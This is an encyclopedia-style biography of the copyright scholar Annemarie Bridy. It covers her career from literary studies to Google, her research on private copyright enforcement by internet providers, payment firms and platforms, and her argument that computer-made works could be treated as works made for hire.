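# Annemarie Bridy: copyright scholar and Google copyright counsel

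## From literary studies to Google: Bridy's career

Annemarie Bridy is an American copyright scholar who joined the law faculty of the University of Idaho in 2007 and is now Senior Copyright Counsel at Google. She is known mainly for her research on how private companies that act as intermediaries, such as internet providers, platforms, search engines and payment firms, police copyright online. She has also written about who counts as the author of works made by software, and has more recently spoken in public about copyright and generative AI.

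### Education and law practice

Bridy studied literature before turning to law. She earned a BA summa cum laude at Boston University, then an MA and, in 1998, a PhD in English literature at the University of California, Irvine. *Annemarie Bridy*, a biography on the website of Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy center at the University of Colorado, lists two humanities fellowships from her Irvine years, one of them a Mellon. According to the University of Idaho's *Annemarie Bridy Wins University Mid-Career Award*, she had wanted to become an English professor, and at Irvine she taught undergraduates expository writing and the English novel.

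Looking for a different career, she moved back to the Philadelphia area and took a job writing questions for the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. She did not want to do that for the rest of her life, so she enrolled in evening classes at Temple University's law school. She was a member of the *Temple Law Review* and graduated magna cum laude in 2004. Her later biographies list the intersection of copyright law and literary theory among the subjects of her publications.

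Bridy then clerked for two federal judges, researching cases and helping to draft opinions. The first was William H. Yohn, Jr., a trial judge in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, and the second was Dolores K. Sloviter of the Third Circuit, which hears appeals from that district. Bridy next joined Montgomery, McCracken, Walker & Rhoads, a Philadelphia firm, as a litigation associate. She worked on complex commercial litigation, not copyright. After about a year and a half, she decided that she wanted to teach again.

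### The University of Idaho

The University of Idaho called Bridy back almost immediately after she interviewed at the annual conference in Washington where American law schools do much of their hiring. When asked on the phone what she knew about Moscow, Idaho, where the university has its main campus, she said it was "very beautiful and very remote." She joined the faculty in 2007 and became a full professor in 2014.

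Bridy taught Contracts, Copyrights, Introduction to Intellectual Property and Cyberspace Law, according to her author page on the blog *Freedom to Tinker*. She later worked from the law school's Boise site, where part of her job was to build up practical services. In 2015 she led an effort to have the US Patent and Trademark Office recognize the school's small business clinic as a certified trademark clinic. She then worked on bringing to Idaho the office's Patent Pro Bono Program, which matches inventors of modest means with patent attorneys who help them for free.

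Bridy held the Allan G. Shepard professorship by March 2014, when she testified to a House subcommittee about online copyright enforcement. The title seems to pass between faculty members. A colleague, Richard Seamon, held it for one year, 2006–2007, according to a curriculum vitae on the University of Idaho website.

Most of her awards were for teaching. She won the university's Alumni Award for Excellence five times. This appears to be the same award on Seamon's list that goes to mentors chosen by prize-winning students. She also received the law school's Boyd Award for Teaching Excellence and, in 2016 or later, the university's Mid-Career Faculty Award. She helped lead the Association of American Law Schools' sections on intellectual property and on internet and computer law.

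Her work also had readers outside law schools. Maria Pallante, then Register of Copyrights (the head of the US Copyright Office), cited Bridy on reform of the online copyright rules in *The Register's Perspective on Copyright Review*, addressed to the House Judiciary Committee.

### Affiliations with Stanford, Yale and Princeton

While at Idaho, Bridy also held posts at three university centers that study technology and law. None of them replaced the Idaho job.

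Bridy was a Visiting Associate Research Scholar at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. A CircleID biography from her Idaho years lists the post as a former one, so it ended before she left Idaho. She wrote a series of posts for the center's blog, *Freedom to Tinker*, from the Google Books ruling of November 2013 to at least the hack of Sony Pictures a year later. She used the blog for quick legal analysis of new decisions. One post dealt with a university that put scholarly books on electronic reserve for its courses. Another criticized a court order against "pirate" websites that also applied to intermediaries who were not parties to the case.

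The Stanford connection is looser. In May 2018, at the time of the Disruptive Competition Project's *How to Handle Speech Online*, an interview on a technology industry policy blog, she was an Affiliate Scholar of Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society. Her title there later became Non-Residential Fellow, which means that she was not expected to work on campus. Stanford CIS's *Annemarie Bridy* collects her posts for the center's blog, among them one on the fifth anniversary of the 2012 protests against the Stop Online Piracy Act and another titled *Whose Copyright Office?*

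Bridy is clearly still an Affiliate Fellow at Yale Law School's Information Society Project, but it is hard to tell whether her Stanford fellowship is still active. Stanford CIS's *People* page still listed her as an affiliate in July 2026, but the biographies that Silicon Flatirons and the Copyright Society carried that summer omit Stanford and name only the Yale fellowship.

### Google

Bridy moved to Google between September 2019 and July 2024. *Leveraging CDA 230 to Counter Online Extremism* (2019), a paper she wrote for George Washington University's Program on Extremism, introduces her as a professor at Idaho. Her Silicon Flatirons biography listed her as Copyright Counsel at Google in July 2024 and as Senior Copyright Counsel by November 2025, so she was probably promoted between July 2024 and November 2025.

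Bridy was still at Idaho in September 2019. *The Price of Closing the 'Value Gap'* is dated June 30, 2019, but its page on SSRN, an online repository of research papers, gives her affiliation as Google in Washington, DC. That affiliation must have been added later.

The article criticizes a European copyright law that Bridy took to be aimed at YouTube, which Google owns, but she wrote it before she worked for Google. She also wrote her main articles on enforcement and machine authorship before then, during her years at Idaho. Her public remarks on generative AI, however, were made while she was a lawyer for Google, which builds it.

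### The copyright law behind the work

Copyright protects original expression once someone has fixed it in a tangible medium, such as by writing it down or recording it. Schroeder, Kehoe and Lewis (2020) told company lawyers in *10 Things In-House Counsel Should Know About Copyright Law* that anyone may use ideas and facts. The owner has the exclusive right to copy, adapt, perform or distribute the work, and anyone else who does so without permission normally infringes the copyright.

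A copyright owner who sues does not have to prove a loss. The Copyright Act allows statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was willful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). If a service's users illegally share 10,000 works and a court holds the service responsible, the damages would be between $7.5 million and $1.5 billion.

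**Secondary liability** is legal responsibility for an infringement that someone else committed. The Copyright Act has no express rule about it, so federal judges developed two rules. Under vicarious liability, a defendant is liable if it profits directly from the infringement and could have supervised the infringer but did not. The defendant does not need to know about the infringement; courts have held the owner of an entertainment venue liable for infringing music performed there. Contributory infringement depends on the defendant's state of mind. For decades lower courts found it where a party knew of the infringement and induced it, caused it or materially contributed to it.

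The difficult cases involve products with both lawful and unlawful uses. In *Sony* (1984), the Supreme Court refused to hold the maker of the Betamax video recorder liable, because people could also use the machine lawfully, for example to record a broadcast and watch it later. In *Grokster* (2005), the Court ruled against a distributor of file-sharing software because it had encouraged infringement, for example by marketing the program to users of Napster, an earlier service full of copyrighted music.

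Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in 1998, between those two cases. Copyright owners feared fast, cheap digital copying, and internet companies feared ruinous lawsuits over what their users did. Bridy explained to the Disruptive Competition Project that Congress believed new online services could not start and grow if founders and investors faced unlimited liability for users' content. Section 512 of the copyright statute therefore created the **DMCA safe harbor**, under which a qualifying service owes no damages for its users' infringements.

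A service has to earn that protection. It must adopt a policy of terminating repeat infringers and reasonably carry it out. If it hosts users' material, it must also run a **notice and takedown** system, which works roughly like this:

1. The copyright owner finds an infringing copy and sends the service a notice that identifies the work and the place where the copy sits.
2. The service promptly removes the copy or blocks access to it.
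3. The user who posted it may send a counter-notice disputing the claim. The service can then restore the material after a short waiting period, unless the owner goes to court.

The law also penalizes anyone who knowingly makes a false claim of infringement in a notice. The owner must search for infringements, since the service has no general duty to monitor. But the service must act even without a notice if it learns of an infringement or of facts that make one obvious, which lawyers call "red flag" knowledge.

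These rules discourage services from looking through their users' uploads, according to Sean O'Connor, a law professor who advised start-ups. A service that looks gains no extra protection, but it may acquire knowledge that obliges it to act, so lawyers told start-ups not to look. O'Connor's account appears in the House Judiciary Committee's *Section 512 of Title 17* (2014), the record of a hearing at which Bridy also testified. Representative Jerrold Nadler said at the same hearing that Google had received requests to remove about 230 million items in the previous year.

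Takedown does little against an internet provider that only carries traffic, because the infringing files are on its customers' computers. Such a provider's safe harbor depends mainly on terminating repeat infringers, and Cox Communications lost its safe harbor because it had no reasonable policy for doing so. Music companies sued Cox in 2018 over subscribers who shared songs illegally, and a jury awarded them $1 billion. An appeals court threw out the vicarious liability finding because Cox charged a flat monthly fee regardless of what its customers did online, but it upheld the contributory liability finding.

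On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court rejected that too. A provider is now liable only if it intended the infringement, either by inducing it or by offering a service tailored to it, and knowing that some customers will infringe is no longer enough. All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, thought the rule too broad. In her view, internet providers now face no realistic prospect of secondary liability and so have little reason to meet the DMCA's conditions. The Congressional Research Service expects the decision to make it harder to sue AI companies and online marketplaces, too, over what their users do. Bridy's Idaho scholarship predates *Cox*, when an intermediary that ignored notices took a much larger legal risk.

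**Fair use** works differently from the safe harbor. It permits some uses of copyrighted works without the owner's permission, so a use that qualifies is no infringement at all. Judges decide case by case, weighing four factors from section 107 of the Copyright Act:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the copyrighted work, with creative works generally getting stronger protection than factual ones
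- how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was
- the effect of the use on the market for the work or on its value

Much of the argument under the first factor is about whether a use is transformative. A transformative use has a new purpose or character, which weighs in favor of fair use. The fourth factor usually depends on whether the new use competes with the original. *Fair Use Factor Four* (2024), an essay by a Columbia law professor, considers what would happen if courts treated harm to a work's "value" as a separate question.

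For Google Books, Google copied millions of books to build a database that people could search by word. Victor (2021) found that courts have generally accepted such mass copying only where it is socially valuable and plausibly does not replace the originals, often because the new service provides information about works rather than the works themselves. A trial judge, Denny Chin, ruled for Google in November 2013. Bridy, then an associate professor, reviewed the decision in *A Good Day at the Googleplex*, praised its handling of the four fair use factors and predicted that it would hold up on appeal. The Second Circuit later agreed that the project was fair use.

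## Copyright enforcement by private agreement

Much of what Bridy wrote at Idaho is about intermediaries that do more against piracy than the DMCA requires. At the end of 2008, the American record industry gave up a five-year campaign of lawsuits against individual file sharers and turned to internet providers for help. *Graduated Response and the Turn to Private Ordering in Online Copyright Enforcement*, Bridy's study of that change, opens with the film director Steven Soderbergh, who did not think the government should police online piracy. He said directors would like "to be deputized to solve our own problems." In practice, internet providers, card networks and other intermediaries have done the enforcing.

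### The argument of "Copyright's Digital Deputies"

A later handbook chapter, *Copyright's Digital Deputies* (Bridy, 2015), describes **DMCA-plus enforcement**, Bridy's term for anti-piracy measures that intermediaries take by agreement, beyond what the law requires. Type 1 is extra cooperation by companies that the safe harbor covers. For example, an internet provider might slow a suspected file sharer's connection, although the statute only requires it to have a policy of terminating repeat infringers. Type 2 is cooperation by companies, such as card networks, whose business lies outside the safe harbor and who are not liable for their customers' infringements.

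Type 2 cooperation is harder to explain, because a company with no liability gives up customers and gets no legal protection in return. Bridy attributes it to government pressure. From 2009 the White House had an Intellectual Property Enforcement Coordinator, whose office urged payment firms, search engines, advertising networks and domain name companies to reach "voluntary" agreements. In 2010 and 2011 Congress also considered bills, including the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), that would have compelled such companies to act against foreign pirate sites. In *Internet Payment Blockades*, Bridy (2015) called the office's approach "regulation by arm-twisting," though the office itself described it as non-regulatory.

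Her evidence for this is fairly good. Representative Mel Watt told a House hearing in 2013 that the SOPA debate had helped make some companies more willing to negotiate. The Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), the big studios' trade group, wrote that a company's willingness to sign depends largely on the legal consequences it expects if it refuses. And when a freedom of information request sought papers on the payment agreement, the White House office at first withheld all of the more than sixty documents it found, partly under an exemption for deliberations over government decisions. If the office had not been making policy, it should have had no such deliberations to protect. It released the papers after repeated calls and letters.

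Bridy objected that users and website operators have "no seat at the table" when copyright owners and intermediaries decide between themselves, without a judge, which penalties to impose, what to remove and which sites to block. She fears for free expression as well as due process. In 2010 PayPal, Visa and MasterCard stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks after it published leaked US government documents. No court had found the site guilty of anything, and its founder, Julian Assange, said the blockade cost it 95 percent of its revenue. Bridy used the case, which did not involve copyright, to show how much power payment firms have over a site and how easily officials can use that power.

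### The Copyright Alert System

In July 2011 five large internet providers (AT&T, Cablevision, Comcast, Time Warner Cable and Verizon) made an agreement with the trade groups of the film and music industries. The agreement covered peer-to-peer file sharing, in which people copy files from one another's computers, so there is no host to receive a takedown notice. When a copyright owner believed that a subscriber had shared a film or song, it told the provider, which sent the subscriber a warning. Lawyers call this system of increasingly stern warnings "graduated response."

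The American version became known as "six strikes." A subscriber could receive up to six alerts, the website Infojustice reported when the plan was announced, and after the fifth the provider could slow the connection or redirect the subscriber to a page about copyright. The subscriber could take the accusation to an independent arbitrator before the penalty took effect. The providers never agreed to cut anyone off. Eircom, an Irish provider with a similar private scheme, suspended service for a week after the third notice and for a year after the fourth, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *US Tries Gentler Copyright Enforcement* (2013).

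In 2012, before the first alerts went out, Bridy assessed the plan against five norms: freedom of expression, privacy, fairness, proportionality and transparency. In her later comments, she was most favorable about its fairness. She recommended that other private schemes copy its neutral arbitrator and its rule that no penalty applied while an appeal was pending.

The system also did well on proportionality. She told Seidenberg (2017), in *In US, New Tactics To Combat Online Copyright Infringement*, that people rely on the internet for so much that cutting them off over a couple of infringements "did not fit the crime." Avoiding disconnection also helped on freedom of expression, because a subscriber with a slow connection can still speak. France had tried disconnection after a third notice, but in 2009 its Constitutional Council struck the penalty down, treating internet access as part of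 a protected right that only a court could restrict.

Privacy was a weaker point, since the alerts depended on someone watching what people shared. The result on transparency was mixed, because the companies negotiated in private, without their subscribers, but published an account of how the alerts would work.

The system closed on January 27, 2017, after about four years. Its operators called it a success, but Steven Fabrizio, the MPAA's general counsel, said that alerts were unlikely to change the behavior of the persistent infringers who drive the problem. Bridy attributed the failure to the lack of a threat of disconnection. Intellectual Property Watch's *Paper Finds Little Success In ‘Three-Strikes’ IP Enforcement Programmes* (2013) reported that Rebecca Giblin, a copyright scholar, had compared graduated response schemes in several countries and found "little to no evidence" that they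 worked. Depoorter and Van Hiel (2015), in *Copyright Alert Enforcement*, also doubted that alerts would change people's behavior.

Bridy's two comments to Seidenberg imply that graduated response is disproportionate with disconnection and ineffective as a deterrent without it. She had suggested a reason in an earlier article, where she drew on the philosopher Michel Foucault to argue that governing people also means making them want to behave, and that ten years of coercion had set back the anti-piracy cause.

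### Cutting off payments

Copyright owners first tried to enlist payment firms through the courts. In 2004 Perfect 10, a publisher of photographs of models, sued Visa and MasterCard for processing payments to websites that sold stolen copies of its pictures. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the card companies in 2007. It reasoned that card payments make infringement more profitable, but that the copying and distribution happen outside the payment systems.

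Judge Alex Kozinski's dissent argued the copyright owners' side forcefully. The same court had already accepted that a search engine could be liable for helping people find infringing pictures, and Kozinski saw no reason to excuse the companies that help people buy them. He wrote, "If cards don't process payment, pirates don't deliver booty." Bridy found the dissent plausible and the majority's distinctions strained, but thought the result defensible as policy. Congress had left payment firms out of the safe harbor, so if held liable they would have had no way to protect themselves from crippling damages.

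American Express, Discover, MasterCard, PayPal and Visa nevertheless adopted a set of "best practices" dated May 16, 2011. The International AntiCounterfeiting Coalition, whose members include luxury brands, record labels and film studios, has run the scheme since January 2012 under the name RogueBlock. Bridy describes a procedure that goes like this:

1. A rights owner files a complaint through an online portal. It must show that it owns the right, that the site offers infringing goods and that the site takes the company's cards.
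2. The coalition tries to buy something from the site with a card set to be declined. The attempt reveals which merchant account is behind the site.
3. The payment firm, or the bank that signed the merchant up, investigates. The merchant has to produce "credible evidence" that its sales are lawful.
4. A merchant that cannot do so must stop the sales. If it carries on, the firm or bank cuts off its payments from US account holders.

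The agreement shifts the burden of proof to the merchant from the copyright owner, who would have to prove infringement in a lawsuit. A merchant who objects can ask for a "prompt review," but the payment firm conducts the review and can impose the penalty before it ends. Bridy especially criticized a clause that lets a payment firm keep the cutoff in place, even when it reasonably thinks the merchant is in the right, if the complaining owner agrees to cover any resulting liability. She wanted merchants to have a right to review by a neutral third party who knows the law.

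Bridy was less concerned about the reach of American law. In 2006 Visa and MasterCard stopped payments to AllofMP3.com, a Russian music store that was legal under Russian law at the time. A Russian court later ruled in the store's favor, but by then Russia had changed its law and the site had shut down. The 2011 agreement mostly avoids this conflict with foreign law because it blocks only payments from US account holders. A determined seller can still get around a payment block, however. AllofMP3.com's customers bought vouchers on eBay for a while, and Bitcoin lets buyers pay without a card company.

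By 2013 the coalition had reported more than 2,100 terminated merchant accounts. As of October 2012 no merchant had disputed a complaint. For sellers of fake handbags, that may well be because the complaints were accurate, but merchants may also have seen little point in appealing to the company that was cutting them off. Outsiders cannot tell which. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend recent scholarship, called Bridy's critique powerful and made the same complaint about secrecy. The scheme has outlived the Copyright Alert System and is marked as active on an undated list by the EFF, a digital rights group.

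### Taking away domain names

The domain name system translates a website's name into the numerical address of the computer that hosts it. A site that loses its name becomes hard to find, though its content remains. SOPA would have required American domain name companies to block the names of accused foreign sites. Network engineers warned that this would break up the internet's single addressing system, and Bridy thinks the provision doomed the bill.

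By February 2017 the film and music industries had private agreements with several registries, which run whole domain endings, and with one registrar, which sells individual domain names. Seidenberg reported that these companies had agreed to withhold service from sites the industries accused of piracy. Operators of accused sites got little or no notice and no serious opportunity to respond. Bridy told Seidenberg that the MPAA should not be able to get a site blocked on its word alone. She wanted arbitration like the Copyright Alert System's, which none of the newer agreements offered, and a public record of which sites were blocked and on what scale.

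She also doubted that taking away domain names does much good. Her earlier article on US government seizures of domain names found that the deterrent effect soon passes. She noted that an operator can replace a suspended name within minutes for a few dollars, while replacing a lost bank relationship can take weeks. By her own criteria, domain name takedown is the hardest of the three schemes to defend, because the accused site gets almost no hearing and a determined pirate loses very little.

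### The copyright owners' case

Copyright owners reply that they need private agreements because notice and takedown has failed. Someone can upload the same file again the day after a service removes it. The composer Maria Schneider told the US Copyright Office that YouTube and most similar sites ask people nothing when they upload, and Columbia's Kernochan Center quoted her in its own comments to the office. Schneider thought standard questions during upload "could solve everything."

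Copyright owners also complain about foreign pirate sites. American authorities can prosecute a pirate site at home but are powerless against one abroad, according to *Blocking Access to Foreign Pirate Sites* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank ITIF. The report adds that nearly a third of Americans say they have consumed pirated content online. ITIF wants Congress to authorize injunctions that block foreign pirate sites. This would address one of Bridy's objections, because a court would decide whether to block a site. It probably wouldn't satisfy her completely, because she has also criticized court orders that bind intermediaries who were never parties to the case.

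Bridy accepts part of the copyright owners' complaint. In an article on scale, she argued that the DMCA works remarkably well for material on a host's servers but "has altogether failed to scale" for peer-to-peer file sharing. Owners resorted to suing large numbers of unnamed file sharers at once, which she called dysfunctional. As alternatives, she considered changing the subpoena rule so that owners could identify file sharers before suing, and creating an administrative tribunal for simple cases. She also accused the government of accepting the industry's piracy figures too readily.

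She had already published that view when she testified on section 512 to the House subcommittee in March 2014. Google was by then receiving an enormous number of removal requests, which owners see as proof that the system is failing. On her view, the number is also evidence that hosts can process complaints on a scale no court could manage. In February 2017 she returned to the subject in written comments to the Copyright Office. *Section 512 Study* (Bridy and Keller, 2017) answered eight of the office's questions, including whether any new duty to filter uploads, or to keep removed material from reappearing, should depend on the size of the service.

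Peter Menell, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in *On the Devolution of Copyright Scholarship* (Columbia Journal of Law & the Arts, 2025) that many copyright academics had become advocates. He mainly objects to the briefs that professors file in court, many of which, he says, present law and evidence selectively to weaken copyright. He does not name Bridy in making this charge, and it does not fit her work on private agreements very well. In that work she mostly asked for fair procedure, and on payment firms she gave the opposing judge's argument at length and granted that it was plausible.

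### Content ID and the "value gap"

YouTube handles the problem of scale with Content ID. A copyright owner gives YouTube reference copies of its songs or films. Software turns each into a digital fingerprint and checks new uploads against the collection. When it finds a match, the owner can have the video blocked, or leave it up and either track its audience or collect the advertising money. An uploader can dispute the claim, but the dispute goes first to the claimant. If the two sides still disagree after an appeal, the claimant has to send a formal takedown notice, and the uploader can respond with a counter-notice under the statute.

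A speaker at a symposium that Tushnet (2023) wrote up pointed out that, by YouTube's own reports, copyright owners choose to monetize videos far more often than they block them. In *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law*, Sag (2017) treats systems like Content ID as DMCA-plus arrangements and writes that automatic enforcement has "obvious advantages for both platforms" and copyright owners. Content ID fits Bridy's definition of Type 1 because YouTube is a host that the safe harbor covers and section 512 does not require hosts to scan uploads. Her worry about users also applies, because they have no say in how closely a clip must match before the software flags it, and software that recognizes a song cannot judge whether the use is fair. Bridy, by then a lawyer for Google, publicly defended Content ID in 2025.

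The music industry complained of a "value gap," its name for the difference between what YouTube pays for music and what subscription services such as Spotify pay. The industry blames the safe harbor, since a platform that may lawfully wait for takedown notices has more leverage when negotiating licenses. The European Commission proposed a new copyright directive in September 2016, and the EU adopted it in 2019 after three years of what *Fixing Copyright Reform* describes as intense lobbying. Article 17 makes large upload platforms liable for what their users post, unless they obtain licenses or make their best efforts to keep out works that owners have identified.

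Bridy criticized this law in *The Price of Closing the 'Value Gap'*. It comes close to turning Type 1 cooperation into a legal duty, because a platform that cannot license everything needs something like Content ID to show its best efforts. The law does forbid platforms to block lawful uploads, a formal protection for users that private agreements often lack. But according to *The Post-DSM Copyright Report* (2026) by COMMUNIA, a group that campaigns for the public domain, most EU countries have simply restated that rule and left platforms and courts to work out how to apply it. So far, legislation has not done much more for users than private bargaining did.

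### After *Cox*

When the Copyright Alert System ended, American copyright owners hoped lawsuits would force internet providers to disconnect repeat infringers. They had already won $25 million from Cox in one case, Seidenberg reported. The $1 billion verdict in *Cox v. Sony* followed. Record labels had sent Cox hundreds of thousands of notices, and emails from the earlier case showed employees reinstating known infringers to keep their monthly payments, according to Mass Law Blog's *Sony v. Cox Heads to the Supreme Court*. The US government still sided with Cox, warning that providers who feared liability would cut off schools, libraries and whole households based on unverified accusations.

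In March 2026, the Supreme Court removed most of that fear by ruling that knowing about infringement is not enough for liability. Bridy had argued that companies sign enforcement agreements to avoid something worse. Internet providers now have much less to avoid, so copyright owners have less to offer them in return for a new alert system.

Other intermediaries have less reason to change. Card companies won their case in 2007 but still signed the payment agreement four years later, under pressure from officials. YouTube earns advertising money from videos that Content ID leaves up. Congress is the remaining route for copyright owners who want more from internet providers. ITIF was already asking it for site-blocking orders the year before the decision.

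## Who is the author of a work made by software?

In 1956 two mathematicians, Martin Klein and Douglas Bolitho, programmed a Datatron, an early digital computer, to write popular songs. Klein later explained that people could already write poor pop music at a song an hour, and that he and Bolitho planned to write it "just as bad with a computing machine but faster." The Datatron could write 4,000 songs an hour. The Copyright Office refused to register one of its songs, "Push Button Bertha," because nobody had tried to register a piece of music written by a machine before.

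Bridy opens *The Evolution of Authorship* (2016) with this story. The essay is the text of a talk at Columbia Law School and condenses a longer article, *Coding Creativity* (2012). Both ask what makes someone an author, a question familiar to Bridy as a former student of literature. She answers that the law could treat a song like "Push Button Bertha" as a **work made for hire**, a work whose legal author is the employer or commissioning party rather than the person who made it.

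### An old problem for the Copyright Office

The Datatron composed by trial and error. The program took a digit from a table of random numbers, turned it into a note and tested the note against six rules. Three rules came from a study of a year's top 100 songs in *Variety*, and three were Mozart's rules for writing melodies. The program stored each note that satisfied all six and kept drawing digits until it had a whole song.

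Bridy points out that the Office had no basis in the statute for rejecting the song. She takes the rejection as a sign that officials assumed authors were human. By 1973 they had written this assumption into the first edition of the Office's manual, which excluded works that do not "owe their origin to a human agent."

Official bodies considered the question several times without settling it. In 1965 the Register of Copyrights named computer authorship as one of the Copyright Office's three major problems, because people had begun to file claims for works written at least partly by computers. A commission that Congress had set up to study new technology concluded in 1978 that computers were inert tools and that artificial intelligence was too speculative to worry about. In 1986 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, criticized that conclusion and suggested that some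 computers might count as co-creators, but did not work out how the law should treat them.

Bridy saw an advantage in the technology's slow progress. She wrote in 2012 that copyright policy in the digital era had mostly been a reaction to crises, and that this time lawmakers had time to think before a crisis came.

### Bridy's argument

Bridy first claims that "all creativity is inherently algorithmic." An algorithm is a set of rules for getting from a starting point to a result, and on this view human artists follow rules too, whether or not they can state them. Some generative artists write a set of rules and carry them out by hand. The word "computer" once meant a person who did calculations for a living. According to Randall, a Canadian law student who summarized the 2012 article, Bridy also drew on the cognitive scientist Marvin Minsky, who called the brain a "meat machine."

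Bridy's main example is AARON, a painting program that the art professor Harold Cohen began writing in 1973 and refined for about thirty years. AARON's pictures moved from representation to abstraction over time, as a human painter's might, and galleries around the world showed them. Cohen was plainly the author of the code. But he did none of the painting and could not predict exactly how the pictures would look, so Bridy doubts that he was also their author.

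Whether a program's output can be creative depends on what creativity means. In *Feist* (1991), the Supreme Court required only that a work not be copied and that it show a creative spark, which the Court did not define. Artificial intelligence researchers often ask for more. Margaret Boden, for instance, requires ideas that are new, surprising and valuable. Bridy says that in practice programmers set the philosophy aside and try to produce work that passes for creative. If people cannot tell a painting by the program AARON from a human one, the painting exhibits creativity, even if we would hesitate to call the program creative.

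The second step concerns the Copyright Act, which does not expressly require an author to be human. Bridy had found no case directly on point when she gave her talk. The closest were disputes over texts supposedly dictated by a divine or extraterrestrial being. Both sides assumed that a copyright existed, and the judges gave it to whoever had written the words down. While the essay was in press, a federal trial court ruled in the "monkey selfie" case that animals cannot be authors. The ruling, which Bridy added in a footnote, went against her, although it concerned animals rather than machines.

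American law already accepts one kind of author that isn't human, the corporation. When an employee writes something as part of the job, the employer is the legal author from the start. Congress could instead have kept authorship human in principle by making the employee the author and automatically transferring the copyright to the employer.

A program cannot hold legal rights, so somebody else has to own the copyright. Bridy thinks it would be a "category mistake" to say that the programmer actually composed what the code composed. The work made for hire rule avoids that mistake because it allows someone to be the legal author without having created the work.

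### Who would own the song

Section 101 of the Copyright Act now recognizes two kinds of work made for hire: works that employees prepare within the scope of their jobs, and certain specially ordered or commissioned works. Bridy suggests that Congress could make a short amendment to add works "prepared autonomously by computers." Section 201 would then treat "the employer or other person for whom the work was prepared" as the author.

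Bridy does not apply this to "Push Button Bertha." Klein and Bolitho programmed the computer for their own project, so the song would most likely belong to them, or to their employer if they did it as part of their jobs. Ownership is harder to determine when one person writes a program and another uses it. Bridy's essay doesn't specify which of them a computer prepares its work "for." Boyden (2016), in *Emergent Works*, reads the 2012 article as favoring the user. An amendment would have to be clearer, because it would need to settle disputes between software companies and their customers.

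Bridy bases her model for the rule on foreign law. New Zealand gives the copyright in a computer-generated work to the person who makes "the arrangements necessary" for its creation, and she says the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and India take the same approach. The British version dates from 1988. Gervais (2020) explains in *The Machine as Author* that it covers works that a computer generates "in circumstances such that there is no human author."

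Klein and Bolitho would probably own their song under the British rule too, because they made the arrangements. Parliament accepted that such a work has no human author and chose a person to be treated as the author, rather than treating the machine as a kind of employee. It also gave these works a shorter copyright term, 50 years from the end of the year in which the computer made them (Gervais puts it at 70, but the Act sets 50). Copyright in an American work made for hire lasts 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever ends first. Unless Congress set a special term, a computer-made song released today would stay under copyright in the United States for almost twice as long as in Britain.

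France, Germany and several other European countries reject non-human authorship. Bridy connects this to their emphasis on moral rights, which protect an author's personal tie to a work. American copyright is mainly economic, so she thinks its principles allow something other than a natural person to be an author. The British rule may not be a secure model, because in a consultation that opened in December 2024 the UK government asked whether to keep, clarify or abolish it.

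### Is there a problem to solve?

Bridy had called computer authorship a "bad penny of a question." Grimmelmann (2016), who spoke at the same Columbia symposium, borrows the phrase in *There's No Such Thing as a Computer-Authored Work* and argues that the law doesn't need to answer the question. He accepts her premise that all authorship is algorithmic. In his view, saying that an author works by intuition only means that nobody has ready access to the algorithm in the author's head. But he argues that works made with computers are then not a special kind of work and don't need a special rule.

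He compares them to a musical dice game, published in 1792 and doubtfully attributed to Mozart, in which players composed minuets by rolling dice and following the designer's instructions. Nobody thought the dice were the author. The game is now available as a phone app, and having a computer roll the dice does not change the answer. A composer who rolls dice under a scheme of her own can own the result, partly because she designed the scheme and partly because nobody else has a claim to it.

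Klein and Bolitho were in much the same position as that composer, so by Grimmelmann's reasoning they could have owned the copyright in their song without any change to the statute. His reasoning is less helpful when one person runs another's program. The programmer, the user, both or neither might own the output, and he thinks it depends on how much of each one's expression ends up in the work. For example, a person who presses the button on a camera is an author, but a person who presses the button on a music box is not. This approach is sensible, but it gives little guidance to an office that has to process applications in bulk.

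Boyden, another speaker at the symposium, thinks the problem is new. He looks at programs that write news. Early ones, such as the *Los Angeles Times*'s earthquake program, insert the magnitude, place and time into text that a person wrote beforehand, and the author of that text is obvious. Other programs produce what Boyden calls "emergent works," whose apparently creative parts nobody can trace directly to a human source.

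Boyden's test for authorship is foreseeability, which he borrows from negligence law. Under this test, a person is the author of a program's output only if they could have predicted it with reasonable specificity. Klein and Bolitho knew they would get a simple pop tune, but the notes came from a table of random numbers, so "Push Button Bertha" probably has no author. Boyden sees no harm in that, because the programmer already has a copyright in the program, and once the program exists, nobody needs a further incentive to run it.

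Boyden also objects to giving the copyright to whoever operates the program. Suppose two companies have identical song-writing software. One runs it on its own server and sends customers the finished songs, while the other sells the program for customers to run at home. Only the first company would own the songs, merely because it ran the program itself. This is a good objection to a rule based on operation, but it may not defeat Bridy's version. Under section 201, the question is for whom the work was prepared, and a court could decide that it was the customer in both cases.

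### Does an author have to be human?

In *Authors and Machines* (2019), Ginsburg and Budiardjo call machine authorship the wrong question. They divide authorship into conception, which means forming a detailed creative plan, and execution, which means turning the plan into a concrete work. A computer may do more and more of the execution, but it does not form the plan. They regard even the most advanced machines of the time as little more than "faithful agents" of the people who design or use them, closer to a secretary taking dictation than to an author.

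Bridy claims that it is a category mistake to call the programmer the author, but Ginsburg and Budiardjo hold that when a machine creates finished works at the push of a button, its output reflects its designer's creative contributions. The Datatron seems to be such a machine, so Klein and Bolitho would have a fair claim to have written the song.

A user who gives only general instructions has a weaker claim to authorship. In Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, the boy tells a stranded pilot to draw him a sheep. Ginsburg and Budiardjo think the boy is not an author of the drawing, because he supplied only an idea. If he had specified the color, the curl of the wool and the shape of the body, he might have shared the authorship. Where neither the designer nor the user contributed enough, they accept that the work is "authorless." They wrote before today's generative AI, and it is less obvious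 now that a computer never plans a work in detail before producing it.

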